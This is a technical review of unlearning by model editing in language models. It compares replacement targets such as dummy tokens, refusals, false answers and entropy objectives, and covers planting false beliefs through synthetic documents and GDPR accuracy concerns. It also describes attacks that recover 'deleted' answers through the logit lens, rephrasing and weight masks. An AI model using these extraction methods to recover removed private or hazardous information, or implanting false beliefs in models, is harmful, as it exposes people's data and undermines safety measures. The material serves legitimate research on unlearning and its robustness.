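It seems obvious that a shared dummy reveals less than a false answer chosen for one particular fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that can test this. Let Y be the true answer, treated as a random variable, θ the original weights and U the deletion procedure. The procedure has removed the fact completely only if

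I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true year is 1948. If it had been 1949, the weights after deletion should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Apply this first to the target alone. A dummy is the same whatever the true answer is, so it reveals nothing about it. A false answer does reveal something, because the developer has to avoid the true one. If there are n equally likely answers and the developer picks one of the wrong ones at random, an attacker who knows this learns

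log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits

A false answer drawn from the wrong candidates leaks some information, because it rules itself out. If the only candidates are 1948 and 1949, writing 1949 leaks the one bit needed to identify 1948. With four candidates the leak is about 0.42 of the 2 bits needed, and with a hundred it is 0.014 of 6.6 bits. For a phone number it is negligible. The developer could avoid the leak by drawing from all n candidates, including the true one, but then one edit in n would write the true answer.

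The dummy carries less information, but for most facts the difference is tiny, and the target is a small part of what the weights contain. The search for v* starts from the old value and may keep parts of it that don't interfere with the target. Other layers may also hold the fact. Patil and colleagues' attacks recovered up to 38 per cent of the answers that ROME had overwritten with "dummy" in GPT-J, and the word "dummy" can't have supplied any of that information.

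### The argument for teaching false facts

A more ambitious argument for false answers applies to whole subjects. Suppose a developer alters many documents about a dangerous topic to mix false statements with the true ones, then trains the model on them. If the false statements are as plausible and consistent as the true ones, neither the model nor anyone who questions it can distinguish the two. The result is almost as good as a model with no knowledge of the topic. For example, if half the statements are false and a procedure has ten independent steps, the model gives all ten correctly about once in 1,000 tries.

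The argument holds only if the errors follow no pattern and the attacker has no good way to check the answers. An attacker who notices that every statement has become its opposite can reverse them. Someone with a partial outside source could sample many answers and keep the ones that fit, and users could together compile a list of the planted errors.

Deeb and Roger tested a simple version on Llama 3 8B. They took multiple-choice questions about facts such as the years of twentieth-century events, wrote a sentence for every wrong option and trained the model on those sentences. To see whether an attacker could recover the true answers, they then retrained the model on the true answers to four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, whose answers the retraining could not have taught it. For facts from pretraining, the model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy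 that the original model reached after the same retraining, so the false answers had hidden the true ones without replacing them. For invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the figure was under 35 per cent.

This was a weak version of the idea, though. Several incompatible wrong answers to one question can't give a model a single false belief. A model trained on every option except one as the answer also has, in effect, a record of which option is right.

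*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested training on whole documents of false information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific texts related to biological threats, either with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or with drastic changes and constant references to school biology. They mixed the rewritten texts into the last phase of pretraining. This was not convincingly better than leaving the dangerous texts out, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents helped the models guess at test questions, and that rewriting texts one at a time didn't produce a coherent set of false beliefs. They had expected better results because an earlier proof of concept from Anthropic had worked.

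Coherence seems to matter. For each false fact in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. From this they generated 40,000 varied documents, including news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them and ordinary web text. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The trained models generally used the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them over four rounds of argument with another model. False facts that contradicted basic science held up less well.

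Even these beliefs mostly failed a stricter test. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for a single direction in its internal states that separates true statements from false ones. The direction picked out most of the false facts. The exceptions were all the claims about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about earlier recent events. Claims of the first kind don't help with deletion, since the model has no true answer to delete. (Slocum and colleagues add that a model can represent a statement differently without disbelieving it.)

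*What happens when you train models on false facts* found that, as a side effect, such training makes true and false statements in general harder to separate inside the model. Writing a false answer is meant to cause some confusion of this kind, but a developer would want to confine it to the dangerous topic.

### Why one edit is not enough

All of this concerns training on documents, and a closed-form edit changes much less. Slocum and colleagues ran the same tests on AlphaEdit. They split each description into single-sentence claims, turned each claim into a subject and a new object, and wrote them all into the model. The edits often planted one aspect of the false fact without producing a coherent belief, and the planted claims didn't carry over to related tasks or survive scrutiny. Using many wordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

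This may be because an edit attaches a new value to the key of one subject, whereas training on varied documents also changes what the model has learned about everything connected with the fact. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may still list it among the sights of Paris, because ROME treats the reverse statement as a separate fact. Anyone who compares the two answers can see that one is wrong.

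The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was made for short facts. Slocum and colleagues had trouble fitting claims such as the result of a particular referendum into its format, because a long phrase around the subject makes the key less distinct. An edit to David's mother tongue might work better. It would also be far cheaper, because a ROME edit takes seconds, while generating the documents for one false fact cost about $80.

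But even a successful single edit wouldn't produce the confusion that the argument relies on, which comes from so many false statements on one topic that no answer there is safe to use. One false answer among thousands of true ones gives a questioner little reason to doubt the rest. An attacker who can check 20 candidates, the budget in most of Patil and colleagues' experiments, would waste only one guess on the false answer.

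### False statements about real people

Patil and colleagues tested error injection only to see how well it works. They say it "would not be applicable in practice", because nobody wants a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions. The objection is strongest for personal information. If an edit replaces someone's phone number with another plausible one, the new number may belong to a stranger. If it replaces a medical diagnosis, the model gives a false diagnosis for the person the edit was meant to protect.

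European data-protection law makes this a legal problem too. Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires information about individuals to be accurate, and Article 16 requires companies to correct false data (TechRadar, *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*). In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published its first findings on ChatGPT. It said OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). It also expected that users would take statements about individuals as fact, whether or not they are accurate (Hummel, Reuters).

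According to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes the data to train a model, not to provide accurate information. It still wanted OpenAI to tell users how unreliable the output is, and left it to the company to prove that its measures work.

These findings were preliminary, with national investigations still under way, and they concerned accidental errors by a probabilistic system. A developer who deliberately writes a false birthplace for a real person would presumably have a weaker defence. The person who asked for the deletion could ask for a correction, and the developer would have to restore the true answer or choose another target. A dummy avoids this problem because it contains no claim about anyone.

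The objection is weaker for hazardous knowledge. A false step in a weapon recipe doesn't defame anyone, and misleading the person who asks may be the goal. But the edited model also gives the wrong answer to a student or a safety officer, who has no reason to doubt it.

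## The case for naming no replacement

Wang and colleagues object to the end-of-text target because it adds an association when the task was to remove one, and the same objection applies to a refusal or a false answer. They point out that a deletion request contains only the answer to remove and no new object to replace it. For the triple (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak), they want the model to complete "James Gobbo resides in" with a random answer or with nothing.

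A developer can delete a fact without choosing a word to replace it. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* starts from the opposite premise, that editing algorithms "require a new mapping" to replace the old one. This is true of the closed-form stage, which needs a residual to compute a weight change. One way to obtain a residual without choosing a word is to give the search for v* an objective that uses only the old answer. Another is to change the least-squares problem so that it drops the fact from the memory.

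### Lowering the probability of the old answer

Fact erasure is the simplest objective of this kind. If x is the prompt and y is the old answer, the search tries to

minimise p(y | x)

Patil and colleagues use this instead of the part of ROME's score that rewards the target. The rest of the edit is the same as for any other target.

Probabilities have to add up to one, so other tokens gain whatever "Paris" loses. A little calculus shows which ones. A model computes its probabilities from one raw score per token, and if s_j is the score of some other token j, then

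∂p(y)/∂s_j = − p(y) p(j)

Raising a token's score therefore lowers p(y) in proportion to how probable that token already is. Suppose the model gives Paris 80 per cent, Lyon 6 per cent and London 4 per cent. The first step of the search pushes Lyon's score up one and a half times as hard as London's. In effect, the model's own second choice tends to become the replacement. (This is only approximate, because the search moves a single trial vector and can't set each token's score separately.)

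Infinitely many vectors make "Paris" improbable. Which one the search finds depends on its starting point, its step size and the part of the score that penalises other changes to the subject. In Patil and colleagues' ROME edits to GPT-J, fact erasure damaged neighbouring facts more than "dummy" did. One might have expected little damage, because a search that begins at the old value seems likely to stop nearby, with a short residual.

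### Objectives that cover several layers

Fact erasure targets only the final output, but a model often forms an answer well before its last layer. *TULIP* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about TOFU's invented authors. The researchers copied a hidden state from a model that knew the answers into one that couldn't produce many of them. The second model's accuracy on those answers rose by 39 percentage points, so the copied state already contained much of the information needed to produce them. The researchers conclude that unlearning should disrupt how an answer forms, not just how it is read out.

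Patil and colleagues had earlier designed two objectives that act on intermediate layers. Both use the logit lens. If h is the hidden state at layer ℓ and U is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores, the lens computes a distribution over the vocabulary:

D(ℓ) = softmax(U h(ℓ))

The head projection objective pushes the old answer below the k-th ranked token at every layer in a chosen set L:

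minimise (1/|L|) Σ max(0, D_answer(ℓ) − D_k(ℓ) + m)

Here D_answer is the probability of the old answer, D_k is the probability of the k-th ranked token, and m is a small margin. Suppose k is 10 and m is 0.005, and at one layer the answer has a probability of 0.30 and the tenth-ranked token has 0.01. The penalty is then 0.295. If the answer's probability falls to 0.004 and the tenth token's stays at 0.01, the penalty is zero and no longer drives the search to lower the answer's probability at that layer.

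This objective requires some tokens to outrank the old answer but doesn't specify which. The penalty can reach zero only if at least k tokens each have a probability of m or more. A model that moved all its confidence from "Paris" to "Lyon" would therefore fail the test, though it would pass fact erasure.

The maximum-entropy objective goes further and flattens the whole distribution at each layer:

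maximise − (1/|L|) Σ Σ D_t(ℓ) log D_t(ℓ)

The inner sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary V. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 means 0.002 per cent each. It also satisfies the identity

KL(D ‖ uniform) = log |V| − entropy(D)

so maximising entropy is the same as minimising the distance from the uniform distribution. The maximum-entropy objective names no word, but it specifies more than a dummy does, because it prescribes a probability for every token there is.

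### From an objective to a definite value

For each model, Patil and colleagues chose the layers where their attacks had worked best and added all the later ones, so that the effect would last to the end of the network. They read off the distributions at layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, at layers 36 to 48 in GPT-2 XL, and at layers 23 to 32 in Llama-2 7B.

ROME edits only layer 6 of GPT-J, so the search adjusts one vector there to influence fifteen distributions. The gradient runs back to that vector from all the chosen layers. MEMIT edits layers 5 to 7, and its search works the same way. Both searches produce a specific v* for the formula to write, without anyone naming a replacement word.

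On CounterFact, ROME with any of the three objectives removed about 99.7 per cent of the old answer's probability in GPT-J. The objectives differed far more in how often an attacker could still recover that answer. How well they work also seems to depend on the editing method. When Patil and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same matrix under a limit on how far each weight could move, fact erasure removed 96 per cent of the old answer's probability, but the head projection and maximum-entropy objectives removed almost none.

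### Dropping facts from the least-squares problem

All three objectives leave the closed-form stage unchanged. Wang and colleagues change that stage instead. Their method, LAW (Large Scale Washing), starts from the idea that an MLP matrix is itself the solution to a least-squares problem. Let K₀ and V₀ hold every key and value that training stored in the layer, and let C = K₀K₀ᵀ. The best-fitting matrix is then

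W = V₀K₀ᵀC⁻¹

To delete some facts, take their keys K_d and values V_d out of the data and fit the matrix again. The new matrix should fit everything except the deleted pairs, so the change ΔW has to minimise

‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖² − ‖(W + ΔW)K_d − V_d‖²

This is the ideal deletion, because the result is what the layer would have contained if those pairs had never been there. It mentions no replacement. Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

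ΔW = − (V_d − WK_d) K_dᵀ (C − K_dK_dᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with two signs flipped. MEMIT adds pairs to the least-squares problem, and this formula takes them out again.

Running the model on the prompts gives K_d, and a large sample of ordinary text gives an estimate of C. The missing ingredient is V_d, the values that training tried to store. Wang and colleagues note that some set of keys and values must reproduce the trained matrix, but that finding it explicitly is impractical. The obvious substitute, the values WK_d that the matrix returns now, makes V_d − WK_d zero, and therefore the whole edit zero. Similarly, removing a point that lies exactly on a fitted line doesn't move the line.

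Wang and colleagues make this substitution anyway and add a weight γ to the second term. Since W already fits K₀ and V₀ as well as any matrix can, the problem shrinks to minimising

‖ΔW K₀‖² − γ‖ΔW K_d‖²

The aim is now to disturb the outputs at the deleted keys and leave the rest alone. But doubling ΔW multiplies the whole expression by four. If the expression is positive for every possible change, the best choice is no change at all, and if it is negative for even one, a larger change is always better. Wang and colleagues say only that the balance might be hard to strike. They replace it with a limit:

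maximise ‖ΔW K_d‖² subject to ‖ΔW K₀‖² / ‖K₀‖² ≤ β

LAW moves the values of the deleted facts as far as possible while keeping the change elsewhere below β. It takes each key at the last token of the prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", whereas ROME and MEMIT use the last token of the subject.

The objective increases with the distance the edit moves the deleted values, whatever the direction. Its exact optimum is a matrix of the form a uᵀ, where u picks out the combination of key features that the deleted facts use most heavily compared with ordinary text, and a is any vector of the right length. Such an edit would push all the deleted values along one arbitrary line and would hardly move a fact whose key overlaps little with u. The objective therefore requires no replacement target, but it doesn't ensure that the edit removes every fact.

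### LAW against an end-of-text target

In practice, Wang and colleagues first use MEMIT to overwrite the facts with the end-of-text token, then search for that optimum from there. They set β to 1.1 times the disturbance that MEMIT caused. Before changing each layer, they check which facts the model can still recall and work only on those.

Besides zsRE and CounterFact, the evaluation used a much larger test set built from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned triples into sentences, which gave 332,036 usable facts. Before deletion, GPT-2 XL could answer 26,896 of them and GPT-J could answer 40,182. The table shows the share of those facts that each model could still answer after deletion, and its average accuracy on the three reasoning tests.

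| Model | Facts | Still answered, MEMIT | Still answered, LAW | Reasoning, MEMIT | Reasoning, LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.513 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 19.3% | 10.9% | 0.498 | 0.489 |
| GPT-2 XL | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 19.3% | 0.503 | 0.483 |
| GPT-J | zsRE | 5.5% | 0.0% or 4.5% | 0.657 | 0.647 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 20.6% | 3.1% or 8.6% | 0.650 | 0.639 |
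| GPT-J | Wikipedia | 25.4% | 13.9% | 0.644 | 0.632 |

(Wang and colleagues give two different figures for LAW on GPT-J in two places. For its reasoning score after the Wikipedia deletions they list 0.639, but the three separate test scores average 0.632.)

LAW deleted more than MEMIT in every row, and its advantage held when the questions were reworded. On rephrased CounterFact questions, GPT-J still answered 26.2 per cent after MEMIT and 14.9 per cent after LAW. The looser limit on disturbance doesn't explain all of the gains. With β at 1.05 times MEMIT's level, GPT-2 XL answered only 0.7 per cent of the zsRE facts and 12.7 per cent of the CounterFact ones after LAW.

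The other scores don't support the argument that removal harms a model less than addition, because LAW, the edit without a target, did more damage than MEMIT. Reasoning was slightly lower after LAW than after MEMIT in all six rows. On the 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia facts, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 0.085 to 0.075 after MEMIT deleted the large set and to 0.074 after LAW did. Wang and colleagues measured fluency by log perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It rose from 2.66 to 2.72 with MEMIT and 2.75 with LAW for GPT-2 XL, and from 2.31 to 2.37 with MEMIT and 2.42 with LAW for GPT-J. These losses are small for tens of thousands of deletions.

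The comparison may also understate how well MEMIT can delete facts. Wang and colleagues set λ, the weight on the old associations, to 100,000 for the Wikipedia facts, compared with a typical value of 15,000. A high λ protects the model but leaves more of each old value in place. LAW also makes a second pass over the facts, so a fairer comparison would run MEMIT again on whatever survived the first round.

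Wang and colleagues' own test of the starting point is the strongest evidence against the claim that their method needs no target. When they started the optimisation from a small random matrix instead of the MEMIT edit, with β fixed at 0.2, GPT-2 XL could still answer 88 per cent of the zsRE facts and 92 per cent of the CounterFact ones. When they started from the MEMIT edit with the same β, it could answer 0.1 and 13 per cent. Most of the deletion therefore depends on first writing an end-of-text token, so the displacement objective extends an edit that already has a target.

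Wang and colleagues suspect that the random start leads the optimisation into a poor local optimum, but a quadratic function under one quadratic constraint has no local optimum worse than the global one. The optimisation may have stopped too early, or it may have optimised the objective correctly by moving the values a long way in a direction that has little effect on later layers.

### Newer edits without a target word

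These results date from 2023 to 2025 and come from models that were already old. Wang and colleagues tried to adapt MEMIT to Llama-2 7B, but its success rate never exceeded 0.75, compared with over 0.96 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so they used only those two models. Later work covers newer models and offers other ways to avoid naming a replacement word.

In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) lower the rank of the old answer directly. They return to the older reading of the MLP, in which every column of the second matrix is a separate value. For each token they want to suppress, they find the layers that rank it highly and pick columns there that are both active on the prompt and closely associated with the token. They multiply each column by U to get one score per token, reduce the unwanted token's score, and convert the result back into a column with the pseudoinverse of U. They repeat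 this until the token has dropped to the rank they want. The method uses no gradient search and no v*, and its only target is the token's rank.

They compared this with three MEMIT-style edits on Llama-3-8B. They deleted either 100 invented social security numbers they had taught the model or 50 real email and web addresses it had memorised in pretraining. The score, out of 100, combines how far the sensitive tokens fell in the ranking with how much similar information survived.

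| Method | Social security numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, lowering the old tokens' probability | 24.7 | 35.4 | 17.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 5.1 | 31.1 | 12.8 |
| Head projection | 3.0 | 30.8 | 11.3 |
| REVS | 89.6 | 62.4 | 44.3 |

The score favours REVS somewhat, because it measures rank and REVS sets ranks directly. Still, the other objectives' low scores are a reason for caution. Patil and colleagues had tested those objectives on one fact at a time with one-token answers, and the objectives performed poorly on dozens of long strings at once.

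Lin and colleagues' edit writes an end-of-text token and requires the new value to be at right angles to the old one, so that no part of the old value survives. They enforce this by multiplying W from the left by a matrix that blocks the directions of the old values. This matrix applies to every input, so the layer can no longer produce output in those directions for any subject. Deleting 50 facts removes at most 50 of several thousand directions. For 1,000 facts, they switch to a version that uses gradient descent.

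The nearest thing to a closed-form edit with no replacement is GROM. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, skip the search for v* and write down the residual themselves. For each token of the text to forget, they take the direction u that most directly raises the score of the true next token, and ask the layer to move the opposite way:

d = − β α u

Here β is the strength of the edit. The weight α is near one for words distinctive of the forgotten text and near zero for common words. Putting these columns into a matrix D gives

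ΔW = (w/s) D Kᵀ A⁻¹

where K holds the s keys of the forgotten tokens, w is a weight, and A combines the statistics of the forgotten and retained keys with a small penalty on the size of the edit. It is MEMIT's formula with a prescribed push in place of R.

Pushing a model away from an old answer leaves open how far to push, so somebody has to decide. On a tenth of the TOFU authors, raising β from 0 to 45 lifted the average forgetting score from 0.20 to 0.87 while the model's general usefulness stayed at 0.60. At β = 200, usefulness had fallen to 0.13. The push can also make the old answer less likely than it would be for a model that never learned it. In a test on a twentieth of the authors, a model that had never seen them still reproduced 39 per cent of the wording of the true answers, because such answers are partly predictable. After GROM the figure was 5 per cent. An edit that goes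 this far has arguably stored a new fact, that the answer is *not* Paris.

Batorski and colleagues also used Lin and colleagues' test set-up to delete 50 zsRE facts from Llama-3.1-8B. GROM cut the share of old answers that the model still predicted from 40.4 to 4.1 per cent, while Lin and colleagues' method cut it only to 32.7 per cent. ROME had no effect, which is so unlike its usual performance that the set-up may not suit it. For this test, GROM edited only the output matrix U and no MLP layers. This changes how the answer is read out but not how it is formed, which *TULIP* warns against.

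For multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, which have no distinctive wording to suppress, Batorski and colleagues push every forgotten key in one random direction instead. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on these questions fell from 73 to 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but its score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 65 to 55 per cent. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) uses no push. Its closed-form edit finds the directions that keys from hazardous text use most, exempts those in a protected subspace, and subtracts the layer's response to the rest. The layer then returns a vector of zeros for any key that lies wholly in the subtracted directions.

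Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, compare removal with replacement on the same tokens, although they edit the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and not an MLP layer. They break these vectors into features and subtract the ones that belong to a concept, such as Harry Potter. For comparison, they also tried replacing the vectors with an average vector or adding noise to them. Across 18 concepts, Llama-3.1-8B then answered 46 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the concept correctly with subtraction, 70 per cent with the average and 77 per cent with noise. Accuracy on related topics was slightly lower with subtraction (85 per cent, against 88 with the average and 91 with noise). They also found that it often worked better to subtract more of a feature than the vector contained, which makes the feature's value negative.

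## Whether the deleted answer can still be recovered

A model can stop giving an answer and still contain it. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, nearly every edit changed the answer to the original prompt, whichever target they used. But they could still extract between 2 and 99 per cent of the deleted answers, depending on the target and the test. Their study remains the most direct comparison of targets.

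### A comparison with 20 guesses

They deleted one fact at a time with ROME or MEMIT, and counted a fact as recovered if the old answer was among 20 candidates obtained from the edited model. They allowed several guesses because an attacker may be able to check each candidate, as with a password, or act on all of them, for example by emailing every address. Someone who asks for their phone number to be deleted would also object to a model that reliably produces it within 20 tries.

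The tests used 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. GPT-J answered all of them correctly before the edit, and every answer was one token long.

Two of the tests require access to the weights because they read the model's intermediate layers through the logit lens. One collects the tokens that rank highest at several layers, and the other collects tokens whose probability changes sharply between neighbouring layers. The remaining test rephrases the question and samples answers, so it needs only the model's output. With "dummy" as the target, a single guess recovered 18 per cent of the answers, and going beyond 20 guesses added little.

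For ROME on CounterFact, the leakage rates in per cent were:

| Target | Top-ranked tokens | Sharp changes | Rephrasing | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 54.9 | 55.9 | 32.8 | 98.7 |
| "Dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 99.6 |
| False answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 99.3 |
| Fact erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 99.7 |
| Head projection | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 99.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 99.7 |

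The rewrite score measures how much the edit changed the model's output. It is 100 if the new answer's probability rises to one or, when the target names no new answer, if the old answer's probability falls to zero.

When Patil and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J towards maximum entropy, the edit failed. The rewrite score was 0.0, so the model had hardly changed. The tests recovered 99.3, 96.9 and 75.8 per cent of the answers, which is a useful baseline because they would recover roughly as many from an unedited model.

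Compared with that baseline, "I don't know" hides a little under half of the answers from the top-ranked-token test, and "dummy" hides nearly two thirds. Each rate has a standard error of about two points, so chance does not explain the 18-point gap. But the comparison covers only one model, one editor and one data set. The model, GPT-J, has no chat training and rarely refuses, so a chat model trained to refuse could give a different result.

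Maximum entropy's low rates are less surprising given that, in GPT-J, both intermediate-layer tests examined only layers whose distributions the objective had flattened, and used the same logit lens as the objective. A flat distribution at every layer leaves little for either test to find, even though Patil and colleagues treat the sharp-changes test as an unforeseen attack because they designed the objective against the other test. Another method, such as a classifier trained on the hidden states, might find more.

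### Where the ranking breaks down

The top-ranked-token test gave these rates, again in per cent, for the other data set, editor and models:

| Model, editor and data | "Dummy" | False answer | Fact erasure | Head projection | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 36.8 | 99.2 | 22.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 67.1 | 98.6 | 39.2 | 19.4 | 34.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 36.8 | 20.7 | 41.4 | 31.3 | 2.9 |
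| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6 | 89.7 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 39.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 28.1 | 99.7 | 35.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 87.0 | 89.3 | 55.6 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME, CounterFact | 62.1 | 64.9 | 15.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

In every row, one of the two objectives that act on several layers leaks least, but the rest of the order varies. On zsRE, ROME with a false answer leaks less than ROME with "dummy" or fact erasure, although it was by far the worst choice on CounterFact. With MEMIT, maximum entropy leaks about a third of the CounterFact answers, twenty times as many as with ROME.

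On GPT-2 XL, even the advantage of the multi-layer objectives disappears under the other intermediate-layer test, the sharp-changes test. After ROME edits, this test recovered 41 per cent of the answers with maximum entropy and 34 per cent with "dummy". After MEMIT edits, it recovered 61 per cent with maximum entropy and 42 per cent with fact erasure.

The false-answer figures are hard to interpret. After an edit from Paris to Rome, the model's intermediate layers may still represent capital cities, including Paris. But this hardly explains why the leakage rate is as high as an unedited model's, or why it is so much lower on zsRE. The published results may also contain a copying error, because four of the six figures for false answers in a fine-tuned GPT-J are identical to those for ROME on Llama-2. The 99 per cent figure alone is not a good enough reason to reject false answers.

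### Rephrased questions

The share of deleted answers that rephrasing recovers varies far more between models than between targets. With ROME on GPT-J, rephrasing recovered 20 to 33 per cent of the CounterFact facts, depending on the target. On Llama-2 7B, it recovered 51 to 56 per cent for the same targets, excluding "I don't know", which has no Llama-2 figure. On GPT-2 XL, it recovered only 3 to 6 per cent.

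The spill formula offers a partial explanation. A rephrased question produces a slightly different key for the subject, which receives only a share a of the residual, just as a neighbour's key does. If the matrix originally returned about the same value v for both keys, it now returns

(1 − a) v + a v*

If a is 0.8, a fifth of the old value remains, whether v* produces a refusal, a dummy answer or a flat distribution. Sun and colleagues found that keys for the same subject are very similar across prompts, so a is probably close to one for most rephrasings. That would explain why most rephrasings fail to recover the deleted answer.

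The target can still affect how the model uses the remaining fifth. This test samples answers, and a strong false answer takes up many of the samples. In all three ROME experiments on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the false answer had the lowest rephrasing rate of any target. A flat distribution has no such competing answer, so a small remnant of the old value may stand out.

Patil and colleagues also tried to block this test by adding paraphrases to the fact-erasure objective. This worked when the test used exactly the same paraphrases, but not when the wording differed at all. More aggressive edits lowered the rate but badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

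Some of these recoveries may be due to chance. A model that never stored David's mother tongue could still produce "French" within 20 tries, because there are few common languages. Requiring a leakage rate of zero would therefore be too strict for a fact with few plausible answers.

### Weak edits and weak targets

A target may seem to leak the deleted answer only because the edit was weak. On CounterFact, MEMIT with "dummy" reached a rewrite score of only 87.5 in GPT-J, while ROME reached 99.6. If "dummy" has 87.5 per cent of the probability, other tokens share the remaining 12.5 per cent, and the old answer can rank among the top 20 with very little of that. Patil and colleagues say that MEMIT might leak more because it spreads the change over several layers, but that it might also make weaker edits, since it does less damage to other facts.

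The rewrite score does not fully explain leakage. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with "dummy" scored 99.95, yet the top-ranked-token test still recovered 87 per cent of the deleted answers. The score measures the model's final output, while the test reads the layers before it. MEMIT writes only part of the residual at each layer, so much of the old value can remain in the hidden state even when the model outputs "dummy".

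The score also measures different things for different targets. For a dummy, it measures how much the new word gained, and for fact erasure, how much the old answer lost. Two edits that both score 97 may therefore have suppressed the old answer to different degrees. A fair comparison would match the old answer's final probability across edits and report how much of each residual the edit wrote.

### Later comparisons

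Two later projects retested some of the targets, and neither confirmed the original ranking. Ashuach and colleagues, who developed REVS, tested both how well their edits deleted strings and how well they resisted extraction. They searched every layer and considered 100 candidates in each. Their resistance score combines three tests. It is 0 for an unedited model and 100 if the sensitive tokens never appear among the candidates.

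| Model and deleted strings | Lowering the old tokens' probability | Head projection | Maximum entropy | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, email addresses | 80.7 | 79.9 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | 93.5 | 84.6 | 43.7 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, email addresses | 70.6 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | 45.3 | 37.8 | 44.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 55.2 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 99.3 |

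On GPT-J, maximum entropy is now the worst of the four. On Llama-3-8B's email addresses the four are practically tied.

Edit strength probably accounts for much of this reversal. Ashuach and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise a score that also rewards keeping similar strings intact, which favours weaker edits. For the three older objectives on Llama-3-8B, the score is the same for reading intermediate layers as for reading the model's final output, so the old tokens were no easier to find inside the model than in its output. These edits left the old tokens too high in the ranking rather than hiding them in deeper layers.

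In the other project, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for single columns of the second MLP matrix that stand for a concept. One column in Llama-2, for example, favours tokens such as "Harry", "Pot" and "Herm". They used MEMIT to delete an average of 47 facts about each concept and measured how much of the column's list of top 200 tokens remained, on a scale where 1 means the list is unchanged.

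In Llama-2 7B, "dummy" altered the list more than maximum entropy did (0.73 against 0.81). In OLMo 7B, another open model, maximum entropy altered it more (0.59 against 0.78). Both targets left most of the list in place, though they changed it far more than gradient training did. When Hong and colleagues asked questions about the concept, maximum entropy changed the answers more than "dummy" did in both models. The target that changes the answers more therefore does not always change the stored trace more.

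### Suppression instead of erasure

Such reversals would make sense if the old answer mostly survives in parts of the model that the edit does not change. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by removing parts of an edited matrix. They trained a mask, a list of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits of different facts, then applied the same mask to edits of 1,700 other facts.

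Before the mask, the models hardly ever preferred the old answer to the new one. Afterwards, they did so for most of the unseen edits:

| Model | Editor | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer preferred | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
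| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask contains no information about the individual test facts, so their answers must have survived in the remaining weights, either in the edited matrix or elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them.

They also traced how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers picks up this stronger signal, which suppresses the old fact, while the later MLP layers work much as they did before the edit. The mask removes the extra attention and leaves those MLP layers largely unaffected. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so ROME seems to depend on the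 weights that the mask removes.

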